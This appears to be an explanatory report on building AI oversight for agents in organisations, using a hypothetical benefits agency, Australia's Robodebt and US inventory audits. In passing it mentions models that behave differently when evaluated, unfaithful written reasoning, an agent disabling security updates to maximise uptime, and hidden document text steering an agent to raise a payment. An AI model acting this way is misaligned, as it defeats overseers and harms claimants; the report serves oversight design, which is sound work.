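# Introducing AI oversight in organisations and governments: staged rollout and institutional requirements

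## What an AI oversight layer is and what it is made of

An AI oversight layer is the set of records, monitors, human reviewers and stopping powers that an organisation puts around the AI systems it runs. The idea is older than modern AI, as companies have long monitored their software for faults and their networks for intruders. Oversight matters more for AI agents, which act through software tools as well as producing text. An agent that misreads a case may change a record or send a payment before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has such effects only if a person acts on it.

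Definitions of an agent vary, but according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), most agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Agents are acting more directly than they did. According to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), the share of the tools agents use that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

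### Four functions, followed through one action

A hypothetical benefits agency has an AI agent that takes 20,000 case actions a day. It updates addresses, asks claimants for documents, recalculates payments, sends letters and suspends payments when a claimant no longer qualifies. The agency ought to stop about 1 in 1,000 of these actions, or about 20 a day, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

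In one of these cases, the post office returns a claimant's letter undelivered. The agent infers that she has left the area and prepares to suspend her rent support. In fact, she filed a change of address a week ago, but the form is still unprocessed in another queue. An oversight layer has four tasks here.

**Record.** Before the suspension takes effect, software stores the case number, the tool the agent called, the documents it read, the version of the AI model and the reason the agent gave. The stated reason is useful but weaker evidence than the rest, because IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

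**Detect.** A monitor is software that checks the record of the agent's actions and raises alerts. It can apply a fixed rule, such as "alert on any suspension where the claimant has an unprocessed form", or look for statistical anomalies, such as suspensions at three times their usual hourly rate. It can also be an AI model that reads the case. Here the fixed rule is enough.

**Decide.** Someone has to decide how to respond to an alert, and organisations can make some of these decisions in advance. IMDA advises them to match each type of alert to a response. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. The agency has ruled that a flagged suspension waits for a case officer. The officer opens the file, finds the form and concludes that the suspension is wrong.

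**Intervene.** The officer cancels the suspension and the rent support goes out on time. An intervention is any step that changes what the system does, so the earlier automatic hold was also an intervention. If the officer had found the same mistake in forty other files, the agency could have withdrawn the agent's power to suspend payments, or shut the agent down.

Published accounts often compress this sequence. Srikumar and Nguyen write of observing, detecting and intervening. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from industry, universities and civil society, defines its subject as automated monitoring that tracks an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the matter to a person. Deciding how to respond to an alert should be a separate step, because an alert protects no one if nobody has the time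 or authority to act on it. Delay is also harmful. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### What falls outside the layer

Organisations that adopt AI usually have three other safeguards already, and it is easy to mistake any of them for oversight.

A written policy is not enough if the software doesn't enforce it. An agency's handbook may require a case officer to approve every suspension, but the requirement has no effect if the payment software carries out suspensions without waiting for approval. IMDA similarly notes that blocking a tool is more robust than telling the agent not to use it.

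Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. For example, the agency's agent can read case files but cannot alter a claimant's bank details. The oversight layer deals with what the agent does within those limits. The two overlap when somebody revokes a permission in response to an alert, which is an intervention. Sources differ on where to draw the line between permissions and oversight. IMDA groups access controls, automated guardrails and human approvals as "controls", and treats logging and monitoring as a separate component.

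Testing before release shows how the system behaved on cases the testers chose, while the oversight layer works on the cases that arrive after release.

### Who does the watching

The most familiar arrangement is a human in the loop, where a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, actions go ahead without approval while a person watches and can step in. The technical standard for AI agents in the Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to use one or the other, and to hold a human accountable for what an agent decides.

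IMDA divides the range more finely. At the first level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the last, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The same agent can need different levels of approval for different actions. The benefits agency might let its agent change addresses without approval but require a person to sign off on suspensions.

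The meanings of these labels vary. In Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue*, an account of a London conference, the McKinsey consultant Sagar Shah uses "human in command" when the agent takes no binding action without sign-off, and "human in the loop" when a person can redirect the agent as it works. A buyer who hears either phrase from a vendor should ask whether an action can take effect before a person has approved it.

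Organisations can rarely afford to have people approve every action. At one minute per action, the agency's 20,000 daily actions would take 333 hours, a full working day for more than 40 people. A letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. This is a single case and the letter's writer works for a software vendor, but it is plausible that human oversight is expensive. This is why organisations use automated monitoring, in which software examines every action and people see only the few it flags. At this volume, a human on the loop is in practice watching a screen of alerts and will usually miss whatever the monitor misses. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny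 than it deserves. IMDA expects that tendency to grow as agents become more capable.

Responsibility is spread over several organisations. The developer builds the AI system and the deployer uses it in its own work. IMDA lists more roles in the supply chain, separating the firms that supply the underlying model, the platform, the tools and the finished application, though one organisation may fill several of these roles. The benefits agency is a deployer. It bought its agent from a contractor, which built it on another company's model. The agency is the only party that sees every case, and under IMDA's framework it is still accountable for what the agent does to claimants.

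While the monitor checks whether a particular suspension is wrong, an auditor checks whether the monitor, the reviewers and the stopping powers work. The auditor should be independent of the people who run them. Practitioners have not agreed on the boundary between monitoring and auditing. *New Report*, a March 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the relationship between the two among the field's open questions.

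### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing is worthwhile and can find problems very similar to the agency's own. IMDA describes a trial in which Google and Singapore government bodies tested an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included irrelevant personal details in the application. The testers had logged its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes judged those details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include all the information it had. This allowed them to write more specific instructions.

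The case for going further comes mainly from the study behind the NIST notice. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why results from before release do not carry over to real use. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. Some models can also tell when someone is evaluating them, and may therefore act differently once in use. Six cyber security agencies from five countries share that last concern in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and add that unforeseen behaviour makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment.

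Tests before launch can also miss rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 20,000 actions, and the agency tests its agent on 2,000 realistic cases. The chance that the fault appears at least once in the test is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^2,000, or just under 10%. After launch, when the agent takes about 20,000 actions a day, the fault will appear about once a day.

For the NIST study, researchers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The researchers also reviewed 87 published papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest by following citations. They drafted a set of categories, partly by giving the first papers' abstracts to three AI models, and asked workshop participants to criticise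 the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into the revised categories.

The result is an inventory of what informed people monitor, or think someone should monitor. It does not measure whether any monitoring method works, and the literature search closed in June 2025, well before the current generation of agents. It is still the fullest checklist available to a deployer starting from nothing. The table lists its six kinds of monitoring, with an example of each from the benefits agency.

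| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Officers recalculate a sample of payments each week, and agreement with the agent drops after benefit rates change |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | The agent's queue fails to clear before the nightly payment run |
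| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Claimants ring the helpline because they cannot understand the agent's letters |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | An uploaded document contains hidden text telling the agent to raise a payment |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and internal rules | Some suspensions go out without the notice period that the law requires |
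| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people beyond the single case | Claimants with disabilities lose payments more often than others in similar circumstances |

Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. The categories also differ in how fast they can work. A security monitor can catch the hidden text while the payment is still pending. The pattern in the last row shows only when somebody compares thousands of records, because each suspension may look defensible by itself. An agency that builds only real-time alerts will therefore miss some of the harms it most needs to know about.

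Workshop participants gave a larger share of their attention to human factors than the papers did, and a smaller share to security. Rao and colleagues think the participants' greater attention to human factors, and the long list of problems they raised, may be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. They also record many barriers to all kinds of monitoring, including cost and a shortage of trained staff.

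### The case for constraining agents instead

Srikumar and Nguyen favour monitoring, but they set out the rival view that organisations should constrain agents through system design, with capability limits and sandboxes (isolated environments in which an agent cannot touch live systems), rather than rely on watching them act. This view has considerable merit, because blocking an action prevents harm whether the agent misunderstood, found a loophole or was compromised by an attacker, and it does not depend on anyone's sustained attention. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, as Partnership on AI acknowledges, and a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms its operators or misses critical failures. The six cyber security agencies likewise tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, though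 they also recommend continuous monitoring.

Srikumar and Nguyen reply that relying on constraints alone means assuming you can predict the failures. The cyber agencies' scenarios only partly support this. In one, an agent that installs security patches also has write access across the file system, and when a malicious insider asks it to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, it deletes them. Tighter permissions would have prevented that. In another, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they cause restarts. This is harder to prevent, because someone would have to think of it before they could forbid it.

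The benefits agency has a harder problem. Its managers can foresee wrongful suspensions, but they can't prevent them by removing the agent's permission to suspend payments, because the agent needs that permission to do its job. Only the facts of the case distinguish a wrongful suspension from a proper one, so something has to check those facts. IMDA describes a check of this sort in Tencent's coding assistant. A developer can pre-approve a type of command for routine work, such as fetching documentation, but the assistant can require fresh approval if a later command fits the approved pattern and also tries to write an unexpected file.

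A monitor built from fixed rules also catches only what someone thought to write a rule for. Searching for statistical anomalies helps, and IMDA wants some human review of agents' behaviour to pick up what nobody had accounted for, but neither guarantees that every problem will be caught. An alert that arrives after an irreversible action is also of little use.

The choice therefore depends on the action. According to Partnership on AI, an agent's need for real-time detection is determined by the stakes, whether anyone can undo the result, and how much freedom the agent's design allows it. By that reasoning, the benefits agency should deny its agent the power to change bank details, since a payment to a thief's account may never be recovered and officers can make those changes themselves. The agent can update addresses under a monitor. Suspensions are harder to decide because the guidance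 differs. The cyber agencies' advice is that the agent should not make them, while the Australian Government's standard envisages high-risk actions by agents, provided that people can intervene. If the agency lets the agent make suspensions, it relies on its oversight layer to find wrongful ones before claimants' rent is due.

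## Who approves, who watches and who can stop a system

A case officer who finds one wrongful suspension can cancel it. If she finds forty, somebody has to take away the agent's power to suspend payments, and she may not have the authority to do that. The agency should decide who has that authority before it launches the system. Australia's Robodebt shows what can happen when people see a problem but can't stop it, and those who could are unwilling. Robodebt was an automated debt-recovery scheme that used simple arithmetic rather than an AI model. But the department behind it did much the same work as the hypothetical benefits agency, and officials had nearly five years of warnings before the government abandoned the method.

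### Robodebt

Australian law ties benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office and spread them evenly over the period. For example, someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, might appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Where the average for a fortnight was higher than the recipient had declared, the department presumed an overpayment, and recipients who could not disprove the figure received a debt. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand before the scheme, but by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

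A Royal Commission later traced the warnings, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) contains the overview chapter of its findings. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A former director there told the Commission that the advice was as definitive as any he had seen, but according to SBS, a Social Services lawyer testified that nobody had shared it with Human Services. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, and a director who agreed but felt short of time. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The version of the proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks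 later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

Complaints grew once the scheme was running at full scale. Newspapers published many accounts of false debts, and the national council of welfare organisations wrote to the minister. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. No one had acted on her warnings by the time she retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times.

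Human Services had the power to stop the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems that recipients had experienced. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. But the Ombudsman had depended on officials for the facts. The Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. For two years after the Ombudsman's report, ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the Ombudsman's check did more harm than no check would have done.

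Members of an appeals tribunal also set aside individual debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. In August 2018, an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible, but officials neither finalised the draft nor acted on it. The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone only in November 2019, after two recipients had taken their cases to the Federal Court that year and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged earnings could not establish a debt without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

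The lawyers, compliance officers and tribunal members could advise, complain or correct a single case, but none of them could stop the scheme. Ministers and department heads could, but the savings they had promised depended on averaging. In 2024, the public service commissioner found that a former head of Human Services had breached the code of conduct 12 times, including by failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers. According to The New Daily (2024), he also found that she caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate. (She was among the four whom the anti-corruption investigation cleared of corrupt conduct.)

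An organisation can change its rules to give people the power to act, but it is harder to make them willing to use it. The head of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) doubted that any reform would last unless the government of the day wanted it to. Rules can still make warnings harder to ignore. For example, the commission recommended that within three months of receiving draft legal advice, Social Services should either have it finalised or record why not.

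### The offices and the three lines

Auditors have a standard way of separating these duties, called the three lines model. The first line is the people who run a system and answer for its results. The second sets limits on the system's risks and checks that the first line keeps to them. The third is internal audit, which is independent of both and checks whether the controls work.

At the benefits agency, the system owner is the head of rent support. She runs the agent day to day, decides what it is for and pays for repairs. A separate risk function, whose head does not report to her, sets limits such as the largest payment change the agent may make by itself. The monitoring team reads the alerts. It should be part of the risk function, because every alert delays the system owner's work and she would be tempted to ask for fewer. Internal audit inspects the records of all three and reports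 its findings directly to the governing board.

The governing board decides how much harm the agency is prepared to risk. It meets too rarely to manage AI oversight itself, so it appoints an executive owner, a senior official who is accountable for the oversight of every AI system in the agency and controls the oversight budget. An AI governance committee of lawyers, privacy and security staff and heads of service approves launches, because launches affect all of its members and can usually wait for a meeting.

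A small organisation won't have seven separate offices, and one person may have to fill several. Even then, the person who judges a system should not be the one who benefits from it.

### Effective challenge

US banks have divided responsibility in a similar way for years, because they rely on statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of such models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In the FDIC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), business units own the risk of the models they use, while control staff measure and limit that risk and have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal audit evaluates the whole arrangement without repeating the control staff's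 work.

The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the guidance defines as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the people who built the model and their pay doesn't depend on its success. They need enough technical knowledge to see what is wrong. They also need influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

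Robodebt's critics usually lacked competence, influence or the right incentives. The lawyers of 2014 were competent but lacked influence. In 2017, Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who supported averaging as a last resort and cited no legislation or case law. Neilson (2023), in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that the Royal Commission found the legal teams of both departments "compromised", which in the bank regulators' terms means their incentives were wrong.

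The FDIC text also explains why an organisation can't rely on a model's users to challenge it. They mostly question the parts that affect their own results, and they are less likely to object to an error in their favour. A benefits manager whose budget improves with every suspension, for example, has less reason to object to a mistaken one. Users may even conclude that a model is low-risk because its output looks good for the business.

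### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The three regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and still expects challengers to have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. It is looser in other respects, dropping the statement that control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use and putting the rigour of a review above the structure of the risk function. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

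SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The regulators expect each bank to use its existing risk management to decide on suitable controls for these technologies. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it probably wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt if a bank built one.

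In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". As of 9 July, the request was still planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The current guidance therefore gives deployers of agents little specific help. The withdrawn guidance is the better template for dividing up powers because it states plainly who may restrict a system.

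### Chief AI officers and governance boards

The US federal government now requires two of these offices. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires the head of every agency to name a chief AI officer. The role can go to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. In every agency the officer must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy head, and in the larger agencies the post must be at senior executive level.

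The chief AI officer advises the head of the agency, keeps the list of AI uses and sets up the process for monitoring high-impact AI. The federal government calls AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The officer must also arrange an independent review of each high-impact use before anyone accepts its risks. Only the chief AI officer can waive a required control, and the officer may not delegate that power.

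Larger agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy head chairs it and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and include, where relevant, the officials who run the programmes that use AI. Because the deputy head chairs it, the board can settle a dispute between programme officials who want to launch a system and a privacy office that objects, which a committee of specialists could not do by itself.

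The arrangement is weaker as effective challenge because the chief AI officer must both promote AI adoption and oversee compliance with the controls on it. The memorandum also describes governance largely as a way to speed up adoption. An officer whose success depends on the number of systems launched has a reason to grant waivers freely. The independent review and the duty to report waivers partly offset this, and the benefits agency could reduce the conflict further by giving the job of promoting AI to someone else.

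### One central team or one in each department

The memorandum requires chief AI officers to track high-impact uses centrally, but agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify and accept risks. Preferably, these officials are also accountable for the programme's results.

Keeping oversight close to the work has advantages. Staff in rent support know that a returned letter often means a slow postal service, and they can judge a flagged suspension in a minute or two. A central team would have to ask them, and it would also have a queue. A department that waits weeks for an answer may start to bypass the team.

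But a department sees only its own cases. Suppose rent support, disability and pensions each run an agent built on the same underlying model, and each finds two letters a week that quote the wrong appeal deadline. Each may dismiss them as minor slips. Someone who sees all six is more likely to suspect the model and check the other letters. The FDIC text has banks assess risk across all their models because several may share data or assumptions and fail together. Each business line may keep its own list of models, but a named party has to keep one for the whole bank. Central staff are also under less pressure to meet a department's targets, and there are too few specialists to put some in every department.

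Neither document offers evidence on which arrangement works better. The sensible division for most organisations is to let departments review alerts and stop their own systems, while a central team sets the minimum controls, keeps the full list and decides on exceptions. Departments could then be more cautious than the central team requires, but not less.

### Suppliers and users

The agency bought its agent from a contractor, so the contractor may hold some of the powers the agency needs. IMDA's Singapore framework covers this in more detail than the US documents. Because the deployer remains accountable, its contracts should set out who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The deployer should also check that the product allows enough control, for instance by logging each tool the agent calls and giving each agent its own identity. If it does not, IMDA advises the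 deployer to find another product, build its own or limit what the agent may do.

The most important term in the benefits agency's contract is the power to stop the agent. If only the contractor can switch it off, payments will keep going wrong while the agency phones the contractor. The contract should let the agency switch the agent off itself, and should require the contractor to give notice before changing the underlying model.

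Within the deploying organisation, IMDA gives an example of how to divide the work among four groups:

- Leaders decide what agents may be used for, what data they may reach and how staff escalate problems.
- Product teams design and test the agent, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses.
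- Users complete their training, follow the rules and report faults promptly.

The last item matters at the benefits agency, where case officers will often be the first to notice a new kind of mistake. But the example gives monitoring to the team that built the product and includes neither a risk function nor internal audit. Product teams can easily notice that the agent has slowed down or that a tool has failed, but they are a poor choice to judge whether the agent is harming claimants, for the reasons the bank regulators gave. IMDA does recommend regular audits of human oversight, and the agency should have people outside the product team do them.

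### Decision rights at the benefits agency

The table shows one workable division of powers for the agency. An alert threshold is the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alert, and a waiver is a recorded decision that exempts a system from a required control.

| Decision | Who decides | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the agent or give it a new power | AI governance committee, on the system owner's proposal | The head of risk can refuse, and only the governing board can overrule a refusal |
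| Cancel one flagged action | The case officer on duty | The risk function rechecks a sample each week |
| Change a threshold to produce more alerts | Monitoring team | The system owner learns of it the same day |
| Change a threshold to produce fewer alerts | Head of risk | The committee sees the reasons at its next meeting |
| Grant a waiver | Executive owner, in writing and with an end date | The governing board receives a list of all waivers |
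| Stop the agent or withdraw one of its powers | The monitoring team's duty lead, the system owner or the head of risk, each acting alone | The executive owner reviews the stop within one working day |
| Restart it | Executive owner, after written advice from the head of risk | The governing board learns at once if the restart goes against that advice |

Three people can stop the agent and only one can restart it, because a delay in stopping it does much more harm than a delay in restarting it. On a normal day, the agency ought to stop about 20 of the agent's actions. Suppose a fault raises that to 200 and the monitor catches none of them. If only a committee that meets every two weeks can order a stop, the average wait is a week, in which the agent takes 1,400 harmful actions. A duty lead who acts within an hour limits the number to about eight. A mistaken stop is disruptive too, as a day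 without the agent leaves 20,000 actions for staff to do or postpone. The agency should therefore review every stop quickly, but it should not require permission first or punish a duty lead who stops the agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

A restart can wait for evidence, but the backlog will create strong pressure to resume. Robodebt's averaging resumed in August 2017 without a sound answer to the legal question. Under the table's rules, the head of risk would have had to give written advice, and the executive owner would have had to overrule it under her own name to resume.

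The agency also needs a way for people who hold none of these powers to raise warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff. The agency could require the head of risk to answer any written warning within ten working days, and it could send unanswered warnings to internal audit. It could treat legal advice and tribunal rulings the same way, so that a ruling against one suspension prompts a check of similar cases.

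None of this would help much if the governing board itself wanted the system to continue. Pressure then has to come from outside. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted department heads to have a legal duty to ensure that their staff do their best to help the Ombudsman, whose 2017 investigation had relied on the department's own account.

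## Listing the AI systems in use and deciding what to record

The benefits agency's duty lead can stop an AI system only if she knows about it. She therefore needs an inventory of every AI system the agency runs, buys or is building, with the name of someone who answers for each. Two US agencies found it difficult to make such a list.

### Two federal inventories

An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, and Congress made this requirement law two years later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined how two of them responded.

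The Small Business Administration did not publish its first AI inventory until March 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency's officials could not determine why it had not published one earlier, because documentation was lacking and the staff responsible for AI reporting had changed. The agency had several AI uses it could have listed before it paused them all in March 2025 to review its policies. GAO recommended written procedures that define who does what and record key decisions, so that AI reporting no longer depends on particular people staying in their jobs.

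The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, did keep a list. A separate report with the same main title, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), checked the list's quality. In June 2025 the list had 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022, and 62 entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development, so a reader couldn't tell whether the system was running. Entries also came late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to detect insider threats among users of its computer systems, but did not add it to the list until June 2025.

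The two agencies disagreed about what counts as one entry. The IRS had built a model to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to choose audits of taxpayers who seemed likely to be breaking the rules, and all three uses shared one entry. The IRS defended this because the goals were similar, but GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. For oversight, GAO has the better argument, because the same mistake that distorts a study in a research sample sends an auditor to the wrong person in an enforcement programme.

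Staff losses explain much of the poor quality. The IRS team that managed the inventory lost over three-quarters of its people in early 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. It accepted entries that had only a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none. GAO suggested making the key fields compulsory on the form. Both approaches have merit, and the benefits agency could combine them by accepting a partial entry for a system in development but refusing to launch the system until the entry is complete.

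Even a complete entry does not prove that anyone has done the checks. The IRS list had grown to 225 uses by December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact uses already in operation and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data testing. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that staff said they had done the tests, but managers told the inspector general that they had not made documentation a priority.

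### What an entry should contain

The table shows an entry for the benefits agency's rent-support agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Handles changes to rent-support cases |
| Owner | The head of rent support, by name, with a named deputy |
| Status | In operation, with the start date |
| Supplier and model | The contractor, the company behind the underlying model, and the version in use |
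| Data | Case files, claimants' letters and official forms |
| Permissions | Can update addresses, request documents, recalculate payments, send letters and suspend payments; cannot change bank details |
| Risk tier | High, with the name of the person who decided |
| Contract | Reference number, renewal date and notice terms |
| Logs | Where they are and when the agency deletes them |
| Stopping | Who can stop the agent, and how |
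| Last confirmed | The date on which the owner last compared the entry with the running system |

Each entry should name a person rather than a team as the owner, so that callers know whom to contact. When an owner leaves, the personnel office should not close their file until someone else has taken over the entry. After employees left the IRS, officials there expected the remaining staff to have trouble telling which AI projects were active, paused or cancelled.

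Systems belong on the list before they go live. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes federal guidance with five stages, from "initiated", when someone has documented a need, to "retired". Early listing can prevent duplicate purchases. The IRS inventory had at least six tools that extract data from paper tax forms, from different vendors and in five business units. Retired systems should also stay on the list, because a claimant may appeal against a decision after the agency has switched off the system that made it.

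### Finding what nobody registered

The IRS left some AI systems off its list entirely. Its contractor ID.me used AI to verify taxpayers' identities, and the officials in charge of the contract did not know. The agency's criminal investigators had bought AI tools that gather online information for building cases. GAO found that officials responsible for missing entries had heard of the AI rules but did not realise the rules applied to contracted tools.

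AI can also come with software that an organisation buys for another purpose. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance. The vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not specified, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

The benefits agency can search for unregistered systems in several ways:

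- **Contracts.** Staff can search contract documents for AI terms and product names. IRS procurement officials warned that contracts often describe the result the buyer wants and never mention AI, though an official who had tried the search thought it feasible. The agency should also ask each supplier directly.
- **Accounts.** An agent needs an account or access key to change a record. A list of all the non-human accounts that can write to the case system will therefore reveal most agents that matter.
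- **Network traffic.** IT staff can look for connections from office computers to known AI services. This finds staff who use public chatbots, but it misses AI that runs on a supplier's own servers.
- **Staff.** Managers can ask people which tools they use and promise not to punish anyone who answers. Otherwise some will simply move to their own phones.

Two different searches also allow a rough estimate of how many systems both missed. Suppose a search of contracts finds 30 systems, a search of accounts and network traffic finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second search found 18 of the first search's 30 systems, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all systems, the total is 40, because 24 is 60% of 40. Together the searches found 36, so about four are missing. This method assumes that a system missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. A chatbot built into purchased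 software may well escape both, so four is probably too low.

Federal agencies must update their inventories at least once a year. Annual updates are too slow for agents, because an administrator can give an agent a new permission in minutes. The benefits agency could have software compare the list with active accounts every week. It could also ask owners to confirm high-risk entries every quarter and the rest every year. If an agent's account matches no entry and nobody claims it within five working days, the agency should disable it.

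### Sorting systems by risk

An agency can assign each AI use to a risk tier, a group of uses with the same level of possible harm and therefore the same required controls. Applying the strictest controls to every system would waste most of the effort. US federal rules mainly separate high-impact AI from everything else. Three tiers suit the benefits agency better, because some of its systems need more than an inventory entry but less than constant monitoring.

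Four properties determine the tier: severity, reversibility, scale and the system's permissions. Severity is the harm one bad error could do, and reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. Scale is the number of people an error could reach before someone notices.

| System | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Permissions | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-support agent | A claimant loses her rent money and perhaps her home | Back-payment restores the money but not a lost tenancy | 20,000 actions a day | Changes records and suspends payments | High |
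| Helpline chatbot | A claimant gets a wrong answer, usually with minor results | The agency can correct an answer if it learns of the error | 3,000 conversations a day | Reads public guidance only | Medium |
| Meeting-notes tool | A colleague follows up the wrong task | Staff correct the notes | A few internal meetings a day | Records a meeting when the organiser turns it on | Low |

Severity should set the lowest permissible tier, and the other three properties should be able to raise that tier but not lower it. The agency should not average the four properties, because a system that can cut off someone's rent is no safer for handling only a few cases. One wrong answer from the chatbot usually does little harm, so severity alone would put the chatbot in the low tier. But it could give hundreds of callers the same wrong appeal deadline in a day, so its scale raises it to medium.

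The risk function should set each system's tier, because a system owner may be tempted to relabel a system as lower risk to escape the rules. It should review the tier whenever the system's use or permissions change. The helpline chatbot would move to a higher tier if it gained access to case files, because it could then reveal one claimant's details to another. The meeting-notes tool would also move up if staff began to use it in meetings about claimants' medical evidence.

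In the high tier, the agency logs and checks every action. In the medium tier, it keeps every conversation and reviews a sample, and in the low tier, it records only who used the tool and when.

### What to log

A log has to let an investigator reconstruct an action months later without asking the agent. Six kinds of information make this possible. The table illustrates them with the suspension in which the agent missed a claimant's change-of-address form.

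| Information | In this case |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own account, the model version and the version of its standing instructions |
| Instruction | The task that started the action: "process today's returned mail" |
| Tool call | A request to suspend payments, with the case number and start date |
| Data touched | The returned letter and the address record, in the versions the agent read |
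| Result | The payment system's confirmation that the request was on hold |
| Approval | The alert, the officer who opened it, the time, her decision and her reason |

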